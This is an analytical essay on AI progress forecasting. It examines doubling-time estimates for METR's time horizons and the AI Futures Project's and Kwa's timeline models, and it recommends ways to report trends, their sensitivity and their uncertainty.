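The rate is based on little data. Surveys at Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling time of just under two months. The speed-up itself rose 3.2-fold, which is a doubling time of a little over four months.

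Both calculations are correct, but they describe different quantities. A forecaster who applies the four-month figure to the 4.2 doublings of the gain mixes the two and gets a wait of 18 months, compared with 8 months if both the rate and the target use the gain.

Subtracting 1 also makes the result very sensitive to the earlier answer. If the true speed-up in 2025 was 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the gain doubled every 2.7 months, and if it was 1.1x, it doubled every 1.4 months. The two surveys are also not quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among about 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

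The AI Futures Project adjusted the two-month figure before using it. Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index, so the project dated it to when that trend would have reached its level. This stretched the seven months to a little over twelve and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the impression that growth was slower.

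The adjustment makes sense if Mythos Preview was a temporary jump. But METR later found that Anthropic's index had been rising at nearly twice its earlier rate since October 2025. If that faster growth lasts, the adjustment removed some real progress, and 3.5 months is too long for a forecast in calendar time. However, if staff overestimated more in the second survey than in the first, the measured doubling time would be too short. For example, if the first answer was right but the true speed-up in the second survey was only 2x, the gain doubled every 3.5 months even without the adjustment.

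### Do three similar dates count as three forecasts?

The August model can set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from time horizons, the coding speed-up or the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident as a result.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because although they differ in how they set the target, they share the same assumptions about compute, staff and the effect of AI on research. The same people also chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simple speed-up calculation before he set his inputs for that method.

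The revenue method shows how much freedom the forecasters had in choosing a rate. Anthropic's yearly revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, doubling every 3.6 months. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used a median of five to seven times a year, which is a doubling every 4.3 to 5.2 months. Their reason is sensible, but the observed rate would have made the wait 15% to 30% shorter and the agreement between the methods weaker. Revenue figures do come from outside the benchmarks, so the methods are not entirely redundant.

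The forecasts also vary more between forecasters than between methods. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three forecasts assume developers go as fast as technically feasible.

Differences over the rate explain little of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In April their doubling times were only half a month apart, but their medians were two years apart. Giving Lifland the four-month figure would have closed about six months of that gap. He also adds time for flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. According to the AI Futures Project, these adjustments moved the median in his December 2025 forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032. The whole April revision moved it earlier by about the same amount. A commenter on a forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines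 Update* observed that the two men's forecasts for a later milestone had not converged either, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### The November 2026 revision

Three months later the project brought its dates forward again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that METR put the growth of Anthropic's capability index at about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave 1.1 to 2.9.

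METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the estimated chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the project.

The new forecasts concern a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods gave these dates:

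| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

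To get the earliest date, Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many random combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. When they also required AI to be speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, the date became later. The second condition limits the rate, because an increase from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the gain over 1x doubled about every 3.3 months, slower than in most of the runs that met only the first condition.

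Filtering can correct the model's inputs but not its structure. When an outcome that had less than a 4% chance under the model occurs within three months, the structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. The filtered date deserves less confidence than the general finding that progress was faster than the model predicted.

The forecast also depends on METR's two uncertain estimates. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of it, a guess that METR called very uncertain, the speed-up due to AI is between 1.24x and 2.6x. The lower figure is barely above the 1.2x assumed for May and would give much weaker grounds for a date in 2027.

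This revision changed both the distance left to cover and the rate of progress. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model extended the approach of Bio Anchors, drew the same distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He writes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and that AI is also moving towards it faster. The two effects multiply, so if half as many doublings remain and each takes half as long, the wait falls by three-quarters.

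### Kwa's model and the hidden growth rate

In the simpler model that Thomas Kwa published for METR in February 2026, the inputs that matter most do not look like doubling times. The model forecasts the share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate. Its main equation is:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing 5x a year and compute growing 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year and doubles every 3.2 months.

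Kwa assumes that people do only the tasks AI cannot do, which makes the speed-up 1/(1 − f). The gain is then f/(1 − f), which in the equation is proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. If effective compute grows exponentially, so does the gain, as in Kokotajlo's simple method. The gain's doubling time is the doubling time of effective compute divided by v.

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The table uses the ends and the midpoint of that range, with effective compute growing at a constant 13x a year.

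| 1/v | Gain doubles every | Time from 50% to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 months | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | 9.2 months | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 13.6 months | 7.5 years |

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is at the fast end of this range, which helps explain why Kwa's median for 99% automation is as late as 2032. The comparison is loose, since Kwa's figure covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding. The milestones differ too. Under Kwa's assumptions, 99% automation is a 100x speed-up, which at five months per doubling would come a year after a 20x speed-up.

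In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date is delayed most by 1/v and β, which measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, sustaining the same percentage growth takes twice as much research output if β is 0.3 and ten times as much if it is 1. Even with β at 0.9, the median date moves only to 2034. Slow automation alone delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a date after 2036 would require high values of both. The division of research between labour and compute matters little, because both grow quickly.

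The model starts every run with software efficiency growing 5x a year, so the analysis cannot show how much that value matters. Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of two key uncertainties, so using a single starting rate makes the range of dates too narrow, as single halving times did in Bio Anchors. With the middle value of 1/v, starting at 3x a year instead of 5x would add about 15 months to the result of the constant-rate calculation. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on older data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

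### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine how slower growth in compute would slow growth in the time horizon, an effect most extrapolations leave out. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If ideas become harder to find at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute.

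Compute affects horizons directly through training and indirectly through better algorithms. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons and double the time horizons take to double.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Applying these projections moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and delayed it by seven years at 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its remaining doublings fall after the slowdown.

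For the same reason, a slowdown delays a slower trend more. The next table starts from a one-week horizon at the end of November 2026 and shows how long it would take to reach a ten-year horizon.

| Current doubling time | Compute growth stays the same | Compute growth halves at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32.3 months | 39.6 months |
| 7 months | 62.8 months | 100.5 months |

The slowdown adds 7.3 months at the faster rate and 37.7 at the slower one, so it doubles the difference between the two forecasts. It would not change the forecast date for a one-month horizon if the faster rate continued, because horizons would pass one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown began.

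Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.91), though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how well each developer had balanced model size and data raised R² to 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

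Whitfill and colleagues' strongest assumption is that compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits algorithmic progress, so AI systems can't speed up research much without more chips. METR's study of Anthropic is evidence against this assumption. According to 凤凰网, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, although the public version of the report leaves out the supporting evidence. Compute for experiments may still have grown faster. But if AI labour already causes most of the acceleration, slower compute growth would delay milestones by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

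### Which way have forecasts been wrong?

The most recent errors by the forecasters behind these models were underestimates. METR's estimate for Anthropic was far above what Lifland and colleagues had expected in August. Davidson, assuming METR's report was accurate, also concluded that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had expected.

Some benchmark forecasts for 2025 were also too low, by very different amounts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called that fairly close, but later corrected the result upwards to 72.6%.

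AI 2027 erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had depicted in the scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. The scenario reached full coding automation 21 months after its publication. That would take 28 months at 75% of the depicted pace and 32 months at 65%. The depicted pace was a third to a half too fast, but correcting it delays the milestone by less than a year because the milestone was so near.

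By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, even though overall progress had been behind it. The forecasts that proved too slow covered a period when growth sped up, which tends to make forecasts based on older trends look slow. The misses are a reason to doubt those older rates, but they do not justify shortening every doubling time by a standard amount.

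### The models compared

The table gives the change in rate behind each shift. The shifts for Kokotajlo's April revision and Kwa's model come from the constant-rate calculations above. The filtered model's shift compares Kokotajlo's August median with the November result, so it also reflects a change in the distance left. The forecasts use different milestones, and the largest shifts occur where many doublings remain or growth slows along the way.

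| Model | Rate | Measurement window | Milestone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended | 196 → 89 days | Since 2019 → since 2024 | One-month horizon | 17 months earlier |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's April revision | 5.5 → 4 months | Mainly since 2024 | Automated Coder | About 13 months earlier |
| AI Futures Model, equally difficult doublings | 5.5 → about 4 months | Mainly since 2024 | Automated Coder | About 4 years earlier |
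| Coding speed-up minus 1 | 5 → 3.5 months | September 2025 to April 2026 | Automated Coder | 6 months earlier |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Progress 1.7x as fast because of AI | Since October 2025 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 22 months earlier |
| Kwa's model | Gain doubles every 4.9 → 13.6 months | Estimates for January 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 58 months later |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute growth slows from about 2028 | 2018–2025 | One-month horizon | 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% |

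## How to report a trend and its uncertainty

Many doubling times circulate without the details that readers would need to check them or extend them to a date.

### What a complete figure includes

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact quantity, with the kind of task and the success rate | Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software |
| The measurement window | METR's TH1.1 trend gives anything from 89 to 196 days, depending on the first year |
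| Which systems the fit includes | Keeping only record-setting systems can exaggerate growth when developers release more of them |
| The task suite and its version | For systems since 2023, the switch from TH1 to TH1.1 cut the doubling time from 165 to 131 days |
| The interval, its probability level and the errors it covers | Ho and colleagues' interval widened from 5–14 to 2–22 months, mostly because the second one included disagreement between models |
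| Results for other reasonable windows | A reader can see whether the rate depends on the starting year |
| The date of the estimate | New systems and corrections change the figure |

Leaving out the exact quantity can mislead readers the most. Naam calculates that the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, at the same 80% success rate. That gap is 6.8 doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

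Doubling times for several windows can fit in one sentence, as in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*: about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The post's date, August 2025, also matters, because five months later METR's fit to systems released since 2024 gave 109 days on the same suite, shorter than either of Greenblatt's yearly figures. New systems had come out in between, and the two analyses may also have fitted the data differently.

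### A bare claim rewritten

AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* contrasts that figure with a doubling time of 212 days between 2019 and 2025. The headline refers to "agent capabilities", but the doubling time was measured on software tasks. The article also describes the time horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably" complete, although the horizons it quotes are for a 50% success rate. Three and a half months is about 107 days, which lies between METR's estimates for systems since 2023 and since 2024, so a reader can't tell which period the figure covers.

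A complete statement could use the estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

> In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of software task that record-setting AI systems complete half the time had doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) among systems released from 2023 to late 2025. METR used the 228 tasks in its TH1.1 suite. The interval covers the choice of tasks but not errors in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time is 89 days for systems released since 2024 and 196 days for those released since 2019.

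A shorter version is enough for a headline or a slide: "METR's software time horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023 (range 3.5 to 5.3)." It leaves out the suite and the other windows but keeps the quantity, the period and the range next to the number.

### From a rate to a date

A forecaster should also state how many doublings remain, because the more that remain, the more a change in the doubling time moves the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about five doublings short of one month, so adding ten days to the doubling time delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about 50 days.

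Forecasters should treat the growth rate as a distribution. The simplest way is to draw the rate, in doublings per year, from a normal distribution that matches the published interval, and convert each draw into a date. With METR's interval for systems since 2023, this gives a more than 90% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, ignoring uncertainty in the starting level.

That percentage holds only if the window is right. If the forecaster gives the 2023 window half the weight and the 2019 and 2024 windows a quarter each, the chance falls to about 70%, because at the rate since 2019 the horizon would almost certainly be reached later. The weights are a judgement, and the forecaster should publish them so that readers can substitute their own.

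### Specification curves

An analyst fitting a trend makes many choices that another competent analyst might make differently. A specification is one complete set of these choices. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes running every reasonable specification and reporting all the results.

They tried this on a disputed study that found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They identified five decisions, including which storms to exclude and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the reasonable options into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the study predicted, but only 37 specifications supported its finding at the usual significance level.

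The method has three steps. The analyst first lists the decisions and the defensible options for each, and forms every combination that makes sense. The analyst then runs them all, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them, with marks below each estimate showing which options produced it, so that readers can see which decisions matter. Finally, the analyst tests whether chance could have produced the whole set of results. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms many times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. Multiverse analysis is a similar method. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two differ in their plots and in the use of a statistical test.

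For METR's trend, an analyst could vary four decisions:

- whether each system's success curve has its own slope or all systems share one
- whether to use all the tasks or only the private ones
- whether to cap human times at eight hours
- whether to include every major release or only record-setting systems

These four choices, with two options each, give 16 doubling times. Nobody doubts that horizons have grown, so the third step should test whether that growth has accelerated. The analyst would simulate many datasets with steady growth, the real release dates and realistic scatter, then run all 16 specifications on each. If the simulated datasets seldom show as much apparent acceleration as the real data, chance is a poor explanation for it.

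Each measurement window should have its own curve of 16 estimates, rather than being treated as a fifth decision. A fit to data since 2019 estimates the long-run rate and a fit to data since 2024 estimates the recent one, so pooling them would mix two different quantities.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn against treating options as interchangeable when some are better than others. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is better in every decision, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option throughout, and the median across all 32 may mean very little. They advise analysts to vary a decision freely only when they have good reason to think the options are equivalent. When it is unclear whether one option is better, they recommend treating the results as exploratory.

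By that standard, METR's old program with the regularization mistake does not belong in the set. TH1 should count for less than TH1.1, since METR considers the newer suite better. The eight-hour cap is an uncertain case, because it removes some exaggerated times but also shortens the times for tasks that really do take longer.

METR has already done part of this work. In a March 2026 note, Barry tries many alternatives, but mostly one at a time, and reports time horizons instead of doubling times. ErnestScribbler reports doubling times, but varies only the treatment of human times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows why the choice of systems and curves should be varied too. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index with different groups of models. The data matched quite well with a one-off jump for the company's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before,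 compared with METR's 1.9.

### Global sensitivity analysis

A specification curve shows how a measured trend changes with the choices made in measuring it. Global sensitivity analysis tests a forecasting model by varying all its inputs at once over their full ranges. Changing one input at a time is more common, but it misses what happens when several inputs are wrong together.

Suppose the doubling time is between 3 and 7 months and the target is between 2 and 9 doublings away, with all values in each range equally likely.

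| Inputs varied | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time only | 16.5 months | 38.5 months |
| Number of doublings only | 10 months | 45 months |
| Both | 6 months | 63 months |

Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows this with geometry. If a box represents all combinations of ten inputs, the points an analyst reaches by changing one input at a time all lie within a ball that fills 0.25% of the box. The ball would fill a far smaller share for the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

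To see which input matters most, the analyst draws several thousand random combinations and calculates the wait for each. The analyst then sorts the results by doubling time, divides them into about 20 equal groups and takes the average wait in each group. The variance of these averages, divided by the variance of all the waits, is the share of the uncertainty that comes from the doubling time alone, which is 27% in this example. Repeating the procedure for the number of doublings gives 69%, and the remaining 4% comes from the two inputs acting together.

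These shares depend on the ranges. If the analyst allows the doubling time to vary only between 4.5 and 5.5 months, its share drops from 27% to 2%. A sensitivity analysis can't show that a range is too narrow, because it takes the ranges as given.

### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing also examines the assumptions and purposes behind a model. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) set out seven rules for it in *What do I make of your latinorum?* The table paraphrases each rule and adds a question a reader could ask about an AI timeline model.

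| Rule | Question for a timeline model |
|---|---|
| Watch for models used as rhetoric | Did the forecasters choose the date first and the inputs afterwards? |
| Hunt for hidden assumptions | Which inputs never vary? Kwa's model starts every run with software efficiency growing 5x a year |
| Look for uncertainty that someone has understated or inflated | Do the ranges include the fastest and slowest published rates? |
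| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Have the forecasters tried other curves that fit the same data? |
| Be transparent | Can an outsider rerun the model with different inputs? |
| Answer the right question | Would a one-month time horizon actually change the decision at hand? |
| Vary all the inputs together | How wide is the range of dates then? |

The first question is the hardest for outsiders to answer, as the dispute over Bio Anchors showed. A forecaster can help by writing down the inputs and the reasons for them before running the model, much as Lifland did for the difficulty of doublings.

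### Scoring past forecasts

A forecast is easy to score only if it specifies a quantity, a date, a source for the result, and a probability or an interval. A curve on a graph usually lacks a probability or an interval. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with an AI 2027 curve that reached four hours by the end of 2025. Closing that gap would have taken 3.3 doublings in under five months. The commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, but the curve had no interval around it, so nobody could say how large a miss was consistent with the forecast.

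Cotra did give an interval for the end of 2026, from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th). The interval score rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the result falls outside

Here α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval, and a lower score is better. Cotra's interval leaves out 40%, so the penalty is five times the distance. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure both width and distance in doublings. Her interval is 1.4 doublings wide. If the year ends at about 52 hours, in line with the 3.6-month trend, the result falls 0.4 doublings outside it and she scores 3.3. A vaguer forecast of 10 to 60 hours would score 2.6. If the year ends at 24 hours, however, Cotra scores 1.4 and the vaguer forecast still scores 2.6.

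One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, since a fifth of outcomes should exceed the 80th percentile. With 20 independent forecasts, about 12 results should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unsurprising. Forecasts for the same year are rarely independent, because a general speed-up makes most of them too low at once. Forecasters should also say in advance what happens to the forecast if the suite changes. METR replaced TH1.1 with TH2 during the year Cotra had forecast, so her result is open to dispute.

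### What METR publishes and what is missing

METR already follows most of the checklist. Its time-horizon page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to the analysis code and raw data, separates the two older versions of the suite and includes a dated list of updates. On the same page, METR gives the 16-hour warning, names recent models without a published horizon and cautions readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable systems. METR has also published notes on the measure's limitations and on how scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, affect the results. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics in their November update.

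Some useful information is still missing or hard to find. The entry for 3 March 2026 records that METR corrected a regularization mistake, but readers have to find Barry's note to learn how much the correction changed the horizons. That note also explains that METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for noise in the human times. The 16-hour warning comes with no guidance on whether to keep such systems when fitting a trend. The page's argument for an exponential curve over other shapes relies on a comparison that ended with models from March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth.

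Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two more plots alongside the horizons. One shows each system's chance of success at every task length, so that readers can see how much a longer horizon changes performance. The other shows how the difficulty of tasks for AI rises with the time they take humans, which would help readers see where the horizon is easier to double.

Openness also depends on the companies METR studies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis or build a full specification curve.

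### Recommendations from a 2026 review

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for forecasting human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They concluded that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, tests that stay difficult, and independent checks of influential forecasting models. They recommend that outsiders challenge the models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with results. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

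They argue against looking for one definitive benchmark, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They want funders to support evaluators who keep producing new tests, withhold some from developers and track performance on real work. They suggest, for example, a benchmark with new questions every month.

New questions keep a test difficult, but they can also change its scale. A doubling time compares systems from different years, so they must all be measured on the same scale. Evaluators who follow the review's advice should therefore run some older systems on every new version of the test, including the earliest systems, which METR left out when it introduced TH1.1.

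Sarma and colleagues also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. More frequent measurements would help to detect sudden jumps, but would do little to improve estimates of the growth rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow by 0.8 doublings in a quarter, while the measured horizon of a single new system can easily be wrong by a full doubling. An evaluator could publish new horizon measurements every month, but would do better to revise the doubling time only once or twice a year.

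The review proposes triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. A trigger needs the same details as a doubling time, including the success rate. If the 50% horizon is one week in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks 3.6 months later. The 80% horizon would take about a year (3.3 doublings) to reach two weeks, if success falls with task length as it did on METR's original suite.

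### Will anyone read the qualifiers?

People drop qualifiers when they repeat a figure. The November 2026 reports on METR's update repeated the 3.6-month figure without giving the period over which it was measured. Sarma and colleagues also write that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, but they leave out the uncertainty interval, whose upper end was then more than four times as high. Language models wrote the first drafts of their review, and the human reviewers found that these drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper or overstated a source's confidence.

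The best defence against misquotation is to put the essential qualifiers in the same short sentence as the number. "Software time horizon" is longer than "capability" but harder to misapply. Some writers will still cut the uncertainty range, but readers can discover the mistake by checking the original if it is complete.

A single number reaches more people than a table, but it may also mislead them. Newsroom America suggests this when it cites MIT Technology Review's view that people often misread METR's original plot because its measures were complex. The risk of misreading complex measures is a good reason to give a simple headline figure, but it doesn't justify omitting the range.

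Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a figure and its source only slightly, and less than a verbal statement that the figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports this result from five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), people decided when to treat roads against ice, and those who saw the probability of freezing decided better than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Neither study involved AI forecasts, whose ranges are wider and whose results take longer to arrive, so this evidence for reporting uncertainty is encouraging but indirect.

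Officials or companies may still use a wide range as a reason to wait, so a report should show what the range means for a particular decision. METR's January estimates put a one-month horizon between February 2027 and July 2028, depending on the window. A safeguard that takes two years to prepare, begun in late 2026, would come too late even if the July 2028 date is right. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument for contingency planning. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability.

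Every extra window, curve and subset gives an analyst another chance to find a preferred answer if the analyst can choose what to report after seeing the results. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of specifications in advance and then reporting all of them. An analyst could still fill the set with weak options, so each option also needs a written reason. For METR's trend, an analyst could publish the 16 specifications and the reasons for them before the next group of systems comes out, then add the new results without changing the list.
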